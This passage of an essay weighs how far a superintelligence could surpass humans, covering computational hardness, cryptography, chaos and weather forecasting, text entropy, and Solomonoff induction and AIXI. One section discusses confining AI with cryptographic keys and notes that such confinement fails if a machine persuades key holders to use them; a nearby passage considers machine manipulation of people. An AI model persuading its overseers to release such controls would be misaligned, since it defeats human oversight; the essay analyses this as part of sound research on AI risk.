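Gwern objects that Naam also holds resources fixed. If each generation has twice as much computation as the last, intelligence eventually doubles every generation even under the rule with the ceiling. Gwern also quotes an earlier version of Naam's post, in which the second AI would be only 70% as intelligent as its designer. He points out that an AI could do better than that by copying itself.

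The exponent has little support either. In chemistry N counts things like atoms or electrons, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so the 2 in N² is an illustration rather than an estimate. Another novelist, William Hertling, compared the question to estimating how many alien civilisations exist, because both answers depend on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely (*the singularity is still closer than it appears*, 2014).

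Naam also points to Intel, where tens of thousands of people, with perhaps millions of processor cores, use today's chips to design better ones. Yet the time chips take to double in power has stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a feedback loop need not explode. But a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, which is very different from levelling off.

Even if every number in Naam's model were right, the result would be a machine four times as intelligent as the team that built it. Naam argues against a sudden takeoff, but he accepts that people can build minds with human-level or greater reasoning. His model is about how fast and how far such machines improve, and it gives no reason to think they would stop below the human level.

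In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one. His examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, finding yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Such problems are so common that he expects AIs to find themselves limited by them "just as we find ourselves". He would also like engineers to use hard problems to confine AI, as cryptographers use them to stop eavesdroppers.

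Adams is right that these problems are NP-hard, but we can infer little from that alone about how well anyone can do on them. For the bag problem, a fast method can guarantee 99% of the best possible value, or 99.9% with more computation, and only the last fraction is hard to get.

### Ways round a hard problem

Gwern breaks the objection from computational hardness into a series of assumptions. The first two are that most important tasks are in hard complexity classes and that agents can solve only small instances of them. The objection then assumes that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, gains only slightly more by doing so, and can never turn that small advantage into a large one. Gwern considers each of these assumptions questionable or false.

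One reason is that the worst case may be rare. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about half a trillion comparisons to sort a million items, but it typically takes fewer than 30 million, and programmers use it because it is usually faster than methods with a better worst case. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper on a program that turns planning problems into logical formulas and looks for values that make them true. The program solved one formula with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, although checking every combination of values would be hopeless for even a hundred variables.

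The strength of this reply depends on where the problems come from. Formulas from planning have regular structure that a program can use. Random formulas with three variables in each clause and about 4.3 clauses per variable have very little such structure, and a few hundred variables can be too many for programs that handle millions in planning. An opponent can also choose hard cases on purpose. Attackers have slowed websites by sending them data that triggers a sorting method's worst case, much as the Go adversary beat KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged.

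Gwern also points to randomised methods. A standard test for prime numbers picks a number at random and uses it to look for evidence that the candidate isn't prime. Each round misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that 50 rounds all miss it is below 10^−30, and a hardware fault is much more likely to cause an error. Randomised methods are very useful in practice, but they are a weak answer to NP-hardness, because most complexity theorists suspect that randomness never makes a truly hard problem easy. Mathematicians eventually found a fast test for primes that uses no randomness.

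Exploiting what is special about the problem at hand often helps more. Real lists tend to be partly sorted already, and the sorting algorithm Timsort takes advantage of this. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees badly to follow. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, is NP-hard in several standard mathematical versions, yet many proteins in living cells fold within seconds. Unless cells can solve NP-hard problems quickly, which seems unlikely, the proteins that evolution has kept must be easier to fold than the worst case. AlphaFold only needed to predict the structures of proteins like those.

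For many tasks a nearly perfect answer is good enough. Gwern's example is a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007, researchers had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, which on a journey of 1,000 kilometres would be a detour of 474 metres. They could measure this without knowing the shortest route by relaxing the rules, for instance to allow several separate loops. The best solution to the relaxed problem is easier to find and cannot be longer than the shortest route, so the shortest route's length must lie between that solution's length and the length of the route they found. For smaller tours, of up to 85,900 cities, researchers have found the shortest route and proved that it is the shortest.

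Gwern is right that hardness did not stop people from solving this problem almost perfectly. But people wrote the programs that found the world tour, so the result counts towards humanity's performance, H(T). On this task, a superintelligence could improve on that approximation by at most 0.0474%, which partly supports the objection that Gwern is answering.

Constant-factor speedups and extra resources help less than Gwern suggests. Faster hardware, better code and more computers are valuable when the computation required grows as n² or n³, where n is the number of items in the problem. But when it grows as 2^n, 10^20 times more computation is only enough to handle 66 more items. A better method can help far more. If its computation grew as 1.1^n instead of 2^n, the amount that used to handle 50 items would handle about 363.

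The last reply is that rewards need not be proportional to performance. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. If a shipping company has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, better planning that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit of 3 by almost a third. In chess, as the Elo calculation showed, a modest edge per game can decide nearly every match.

This reply works best where agents compete. If the shipping company's rivals buy the same planning software, competition will probably pass most of the savings to customers. Where nobody is competing, a plan that is 1% better usually produces about 1% more benefit. A machine could therefore come to dominate business or war by doing work only slightly better than the best human work.

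Gwern also compares humans with cats. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and he thinks the extra ones must have brought diminishing returns, since so much human behaviour has roots in that of other animals. Yet humans, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that diminishing returns have small consequences, but neurons alone did not produce this result, because humans also had language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

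### Where hardness does bind

Some problems are hard even to solve approximately. For example, a formula may consist of clauses, each of which contains three different yes-or-no variables and fails only if all three have the wrong value. Setting the variables by coin flips satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. If P ≠ NP, every fast method therefore does hardly better than coin flips on some formulas.

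An anonymous commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, made a similar point in an online discussion of Gwern's essay around 2016. The commenter accepted Gwern's caveats about worst cases and constant factors as valid and well known, but wrote that many problems, including some that arise from chaotic systems, are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. Airlines work hard to schedule flights and still probably miss the best schedule. Finding proofs and software bugs is also hard. Even a galaxy-sized quantum computer might be unable to work out which player would win from a randomly chosen Go position.

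Gwern answered that random Go positions don't arise naturally, and that people can often plan around a hard problem or control the situation that creates it. Neither of them had measured how often hard problems block something people need. Their disagreement was narrower than it first appears, because the commenter still expected a superintelligence to dominate humans on hard problems. The commenter mainly argued that such a machine would not be omnipotent, so people should picture a greatly sped-up human rather than a god.

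Breaking encryption is the best example of a task that even a much more intelligent machine might be unable to do. A common encryption standard uses 128-bit keys, which gives 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A computer that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 5 trillion years to try half of them. A computer a million times faster would still need about 5 million years, and the defender could cancel that speedup by making the key 20 bits longer.

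The calculation assumes that the attacker has no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every key, while NP-hardness is about the worst case. The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which a large quantum computer could do quickly. The one-time pad, an older method, is secure even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. It combines the message with a secret random key of the same length. If nobody reuses the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with what the eavesdropper sees, so no amount of intelligence can recover the text from the encrypted message alone.

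An attacker can still read the message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. Gwern cites the US National Security Agency documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe how the agency hacked computers, tapped cables and intercepted equipment in the mail. The commenter replied that such attacks require access to the device, so defenders at least know what they must protect. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, also says that some cryptography will probably resist a superintelligence, but that this is unlikely to matter much to a machine powerful enough to destroy the computer and its owner.

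Adams's proposal to confine AI with hard problems has the same weakness. A key can stop a machine from reading a file or signing an order, as long as nobody leaks the key or lets the machine persuade them to use it. Within those limits, hardness favours the weaker party, because people who hold the key never have to solve the hard problem and so don't need to be as good at breaking codes as the machine.

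### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use complexity theory more ambitiously in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable. If they were right, there would be strong reason to doubt premise 3, at least for machines that learn to match people from examples of human behaviour.

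In the thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. If a quarter of the possible behaviours in each situation are human-like, chance is 25%, and her program has to beat that by a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of their length.

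The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, an algorithm receives bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised solution.

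Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give the method the labelled strings, let it produce a program, and test that program on new examples. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, while repeated failures would make the second almost certain. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, Ingenia can't have one.

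Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They take its apparent successes as a sign that nobody has tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the proof. D is at first the distribution of human behaviour, but the step from Perfect-vs-Chance works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution that a fast program can generate, including ones unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every such distribution, a kind of result known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

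Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although programs have done it successfully since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula intractable because solving formulas in general is NP-hard. A computer can solve the formula quickly if each of its clauses has only two variables.

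Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, and one can take it further. Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that some program behaves as humans do. A learning method that ignored its data and always printed that program would immediately solve Ingenia's problem for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a proof of intractability has to exclude every method that exists, including those nobody has found. The proof can therefore work only if it covers many different distributions, and it cannot show how hard it is to find the program that behaves as humans do.

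Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that parts of human behaviour must be impossible to learn because people can carry out all sorts of procedures, including encryption. If the data include the steps people write down on the way to an answer, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a human nor a machine could predict the encrypted text, so a machine's failure would be of little interest.

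Guerzhoy also notes that every real learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their bias suits natural images. Children learn to behave like humans in a couple of decades, presumably helped by biases that evolution gave them, so human behaviour is learnable from a suitable starting point. It is an open question whether engineers can find such a starting point for machines, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that they can.

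Even a valid version of the theorem would be about imitating people, and a machine can surpass people without imitating them. Gwern reports that the original AlphaGo, which trained on human games, predicted human experts' moves about 55% of the time. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, predicted the experts' moves only about 51% of the time but was by far the stronger player.

### The same limit for people and machines

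Computational hardness limits people as well as machines, so a hardness result alone does not rule out either being far ahead of the other. In a discussion with Gwern, lazygraduatestudent argued that a hard task does not prevent machines from dominating, since "if the task is hard, humans can't do it either". Gwern replied that Naam could still argue that the two might be equally powerful if neither can solve harder problems than the other.

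A hardness theorem does not show that AI and humans are equally capable, because it does not show that both are close to the same limit. Two agents with the same budget can face the same NP-hard problem, and one can solve cases with 50 items while the other uses a better method to solve cases with 363. The theorem does not determine whether the human or the AI has the better method.

We can use a limit on algorithms to judge how far a machine could surpass people only if we also know how close people already are to that limit. We know both for the travelling-salesman tour of the world's cities, where a machine could beat the best known tour by less than 0.05%. Researchers could in principle calculate a similar figure for an airline's schedule, if a relaxed version of the problem gave a tight enough bound. But nobody has a proven optimum to compare with human performance in designing a drug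 or running a research programme, and calling these tasks hard does not provide one.

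## What no reasoner can predict

Unlimited computation would be enough to solve any scheduling problem, but not to predict a coin toss. On some tasks, even a perfect reasoner could do only slightly better than humans because the outcomes themselves are hard to predict.

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A forecaster picks up a coin without knowing its kind, gives a probability for each result, and receives a penalty of log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability given to the result that occurs. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 80% averages a penalty of 1.32 bits per toss. A perfect reasoner with the same information gives heads 50% and averages 1 bit. One who also knows the coin's kind averages 0.47 bits.

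The poor forecaster's penalty therefore consists of 0.32 bits from bad reasoning, 0.53 from missing data and 0.47 from noise, the uncertainty that remains when a forecaster knows everything there is to know. Greater intelligence removes only the first part. Noise lowers the optimum O(T,R) for every budget R, while missing data lowers it only for budgets that lack the data.

### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the state of everything at one instant and could calculate the whole future from it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. Their essay introduces a series on chaos for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially:

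e(t) = e(0) × exp(λt),

where e(0) is the error in the first measurement, e(t) is the error after time t and λ is the growth rate. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some size E, which happens at

T = ln(E / e(0)) / λ.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides e(0) by 1,000 and adds ln(1000)/λ ≈ 6.9/λ to T. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so T grows by about ten days. Adding another ten days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

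In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, according to the forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. Someone who knew the position to within a nanometre would be wrong by a centimetre after ten collisions, and a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by only about four collisions. Precision also has a limit. Heninger and Johnson point out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, which chaos can amplify until it is visible.

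Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why a task might leave little room to outperform people. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, like predicting a chaotic system far ahead. They assume a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as physics permits, so the limit also applies to every weaker system.

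Averages in a chaotic system are often still predictable. Climate records let people estimate how often it rains in Paris in a given month, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. A superintelligence might find better statistics of this kind than people have. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also consider the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is unclear whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different behaviour. They think some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to manipulate people precisely over a long period. This would give less protection against cruder manipulation, such as email fraud aimed at a million people, because the sender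 does not need to know who will reply.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argued that a capable system would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. Casinos make money without forecasting a single roulette spin, and a pilot corrects for each gust as it comes. Chaos therefore severely limits long-range forecasts, but it is much less limiting for tasks where an agent can observe the results and adjust.

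### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, not to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whom textbooks usually credit. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

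Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, which gave a reason to think that no measurement could push the limit back very far. An error in a single cloud grows within hours and then spreads to larger weather systems. If errors of every size doubled in five days, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would add 50 days to a forecast, and perfect measurements would allow forecasts of any length. But suppose the first tenfold improvement adds four days, the second adds two, the third adds one, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds eight days, however good the instruments become, and this kind of cap is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

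Later estimates of the limit have been somewhat higher. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which reducing today's measurement errors by a factor of ten would make forecasts outside the tropics useful for about 15 days. In detailed simulations, errors kept growing for 17 days outside the tropics and for more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gave some skill up to about 23 days. Other researchers have argued that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out processes needed to estimate the limit for the real atmosphere, and Lorenz later accepted this.

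AI models trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather have since changed how people forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. So far, they have mostly improved accuracy within the usual forecast range. The AI model Pangu-Weather is useful for 9.3 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal.

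These models have already shown that forecasting from past data alone does not take 10^30 years of records, as an earlier estimate held. The estimate applied only to a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and expects the same weather to follow, though people took it as a limit on every method. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather develops, and it can apply what happened in one region to another.

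Vonich and Hakim also challenged the two-week limit, using GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with what happened, and calculated how small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. Then they made those changes and repeated the process, starting with two days of weather and adding three days at a time. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the process to 32 days. Those forecasts met the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33.

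None of these were real forecasts, because the method needs to know the weather it is predicting. Knowing the outcome makes the problem much easier, since small changes to the start of a chaotic process have large effects later, and one can search for changes that happen to produce that outcome. Vonich and Hakim answer that each adjusted state had to match the weather at every step for weeks, and that the average adjustment made physical sense. It strengthened tropical air circulation, which other evidence suggests the weather records understate.

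Vonich and Hakim also tested the adjusted starting states in a second model, Pangu-Weather, and the results give more reason for caution. At four days, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted information, but Vonich and Hakim accept that part of each adjustment compensates for GraphCast's faults.

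They also suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought, since AI models forecast well without showing the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute this to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes, so the models learn the average effect of those processes without the rapid growth of errors. The team tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data, but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. The system did have the effect, so an AI model's good forecasts do not show that the atmosphere lacks it.

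The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, but nobody has established a longer one. A forecaster would have to find the better starting state without seeing the future, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether that is possible.

### The entropy of text

Weather forecasters can at least check their models against physics. Nobody has equations for what a person will write next. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their usual score is the same penalty as in the coin example. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, then

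average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the average penalty for someone who knows the true probabilities. D(p‖q) is the extra penalty for using the wrong probabilities. It is never below zero, so the best possible score is the entropy.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess each next letter of a passage from the text before it. They guessed until they were right, and he recorded how many guesses each letter took. An identical twin of the guesser, making the same guesses, could reconstruct the passage from those numbers, so they contain all its information. When people could see the previous 100 letters, Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 for random strings of letters and spaces.

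The lower figure is a true minimum only if the people guessed as well as anyone could, because one reasoner may find a pattern where another sees noise. For example, someone who doesn't recognise the digits of π will guess about one in ten correctly, and Shannon's method would then put the entropy at 3.3 bits per digit. But a short program can predict every digit, so the true entropy is zero.

People do miss such patterns, as comparisons with language models have shown. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the internet. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with less than a thousandth as many parameters still beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26%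 and 32%, so practice made little difference. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely, and again they did worse than fairly small models.

Part of the gap comes from the format, since people rarely think in tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win because they store more general knowledge than a person does, in which case their advantage would come more from data than from reasoning. Pooling guesses did not help people much either. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study in which the combined guesses of 50 people about a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

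These results prove that it is possible to do better than unaided people at this task, but they cannot show how much better. Any model's average penalty is an upper bound on the entropy, because D(p‖q) cannot be negative. In one comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues, successively larger models scored about 4.9, 4.2 and 3.6 bits per token, with wide margins of error. The next model may lower the bound again. Proving that no model could score below some figure would require the true probabilities, which nobody has because most long passages occur only once. The entropy also depends on what the predictor knows. For example, a novel is more predictable to someone who has read the author's notes.

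### How much a few observations can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much more a better reasoner could learn from the data it has. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to flicker in a message of one bit per second. It stops after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits, and a second message arrives ten years later. Scientists work out that the messages are pictures of a world with different physics, and after a few more pictures they can predict the next one.

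Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Even within that limit, 8,000 bits of relevant evidence could in principle single out a theory that takes 1,000 bytes to write down, and one webcam image can contain millions of bits.

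The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of the bits in a video of the apple are irrelevant to gravity. Once 20 frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. A video of both would show them falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract each other.

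Several other theories explain the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Even a reasoner who guessed that an enormous mass lies out of view could not tell how its pull weakens with distance. Over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface, gravity changes by about 3 parts in 10 million under an inverse-square law and about 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law, and no webcam can detect the difference.

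Bayes' rule explains why intelligence cannot settle the matter. For two theories A and B and data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)].

If both theories predict the data equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change, however much data of the same kind the reasoner collects. The reasoner can only rely on its prior preference, such as a preference for simpler theories. In the case of the three frames of an apple, the simpler theory is wrong.

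Observation alone can also fail to separate cause from effect. Raye notes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that some causal structures produce the same observations, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. In the simplest case, the joint probabilities of two related quantities x and y can always be written both as P(x)P(y|x), as if x caused y, and as P(y)P(x|y), as if y caused x. To learn whether x causes y without further assumptions, someone has to change x and see whether y responds.

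titotal's criticism succeeds against the claim that a few frames would make general relativity likely. Yudkowsky's wording was weaker, and a superintelligence might well list the theory among many others. But a long list of possible theories is of little practical use until an experiment shortens it. The two agree on more than the argument suggests, since titotal also expects that an AI with all the observations that physicists had could find their laws far faster than they did.

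For science, then, the headroom depends on how much existing data contains that people have not noticed.

### When more intelligence helps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the benefit of extra intelligence varies from task to task. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and over what period.

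He lists five things that can limit an intelligent system. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed, and one experiment often depends on the results of another. Data may be missing. Some systems are chaotic, and he expects even a very powerful AI to predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws and customs restrict what anyone may do, and physics sets limits that can't be broken.

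His example of missing data is particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they built a bigger accelerator sooner. He expects high returns to intelligence in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

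His best evidence is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that comes from a bacterial defence system. Biologists had known about the system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He also observes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. But successful scientists attract better students and more money, which would produce repeat discoveries even if luck decided the first one. And CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight, when the many bacterial mechanisms that turned out to have no such use are forgotten. The case does show that a valuable idea can lie unused for decades, but the factor of ten is still a guess by someone whose company sells AI.

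Amodei expects the limits to loosen over time as intelligent systems design better instruments and find faster substitutes for slow experiments. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

### Noise, data or reasoning

A practical way to find what limits performance on a task is to ask what would improve the result. Reasoning is the limit if a better thinker with the same information would do better, and data is the limit if only new observations would help. If neither would help, the remaining error is noise.

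| Task | Main limit | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the toss of a fair coin in advance | Noise | Nothing |
| Forecasting the weather on one day three months ahead | Noise, amplified by chaos | Better measurements, with small and shrinking gains |
| Choosing between rival theories in particle physics | Data | A larger accelerator |
| Learning whether a new drug works in people | Data | A clinical trial, which takes time |
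| Seeing a use for a known bacterial mechanism | Reasoning | Better ideas, then experiments to test them |
| Proving a theorem or choosing a chess move | Reasoning | Better methods or more computation |
| Predicting the next word of a text | Unknown mixture | Better models, down to an unknown limit |

Better reasoning gives a machine a direct advantage only on tasks limited by reasoning. On tasks limited by data, it has to gain its advantage by choosing better experiments or running more of them at once.

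Something that seems impossible to predict from existing data can also turn out to be predictable. Until AlphaFold worked, nobody could be sure that laboratories had already measured enough protein structures for a program to predict new ones.

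## Why the ceiling on intelligence cannot be calculated

A reasoner that found every pattern in its data would do as well as the data allow. Mathematicians have defined such a reasoner and can prove how well it would predict. They have also extended the definition from predicting to acting, which gives intelligence a mathematical ceiling. But nobody can calculate how far above human intelligence that ceiling is.

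### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published the main idea behind Solomonoff induction in 1964. The method represents everything observed so far as a string of bits and considers every computer program whose output begins with that string. Each program is a possible explanation of the data, and whatever it prints next is a prediction. A program of length l bits gets the weight 2^−l, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then compares the total weight of the programs that print 0 next with the total for those that print 1.

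For example, if the bits so far are 01010101, a 20-bit program might repeat 01 forever, and a 30-bit program might print those eight bits and then only ones. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so if these were the only two programs, the next bit would be 0 with a probability of 99.9%. The method gives simpler explanations more weight but keeps every one that still fits.

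Let μ be the environment, meaning the true probabilities that produce the bits. K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, builds on a result that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Take the gap between the predicted and the true probability at each step, square it, and add up the squares over the whole sequence. The expected total is at most

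(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.347 × K(μ),

apart from a constant that does not depend on μ.

The proof uses the same penalty as the coin example in the previous section. The shortest program for μ has weight 2^−K(μ), so Solomonoff induction assigns any sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times its true probability. Its total penalty is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than the penalty of someone who knows μ. At each step, the squared gap is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected extra penalty, so summing over all steps gives the bound.

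With K(μ) = 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, the average squared gap is therefore at most about 0.000347, so the typical gap is under 2 percentage points. The bound is much less useful early on, because a learner that assigns a probability of 50% when the next bit is certain adds only 0.25 to the total and could do this almost 1,400 times before reaching 347. If the shortest description of an environment were a gigabyte long, the total could be as high as 2.8 billion.

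Noise adds little to the learner's disadvantage. Hutter also compares Solomonoff induction with a predictor that uses the true probabilities. Both guess at random according to the probabilities they assign. If noise causes the second predictor to make a million errors and K(μ) is 1,000 bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 38,000 more, again ignoring the constant.

The guarantee is weaker when only some of the bits follow a pattern. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) discuss sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every bit appears twice and only the second of each pair is predictable. The errors on the predictable bits shrink to zero, but the bound on their total grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better bound for bits that follow a classification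 rule, if a program can compute the rule within a fixed time limit.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Doing so requires determining which programs will eventually print the observed string, and a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print it. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine whether it will. K(μ) is not computable for the same reason, since a shorter program that is still running may turn out to be a correct description. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but we cannot tell how far it still is from the true value.

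### A score for general intelligence

An intelligent agent must act as well as predict. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter accounted for action in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. In one example, two coins are in the air and the agent guesses how many will land heads. It keeps the coins if it is right, so with fair coins it should always guess one head.

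Let V(μ,π) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π),

where the sum covers every computable environment. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple environments count for more.

These weights favour generalists. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, to the score. Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

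AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Before each action, it considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weighted much as in Solomonoff induction. It works out what every possible course of action would earn in each environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its score is less than 1 because some environments give no reward no matter what the agent does. That score is the ceiling on intelligence under this definition.

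Calculating the ceiling would require computing K(μ) for every environment μ, which is impossible. Even if K(μ) were known, working through every possible future would take far too much computation. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that Υ is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

The human score is unknown too, so the gap between it and the ceiling cannot be calculated. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they are unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

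### The choice of reference machine

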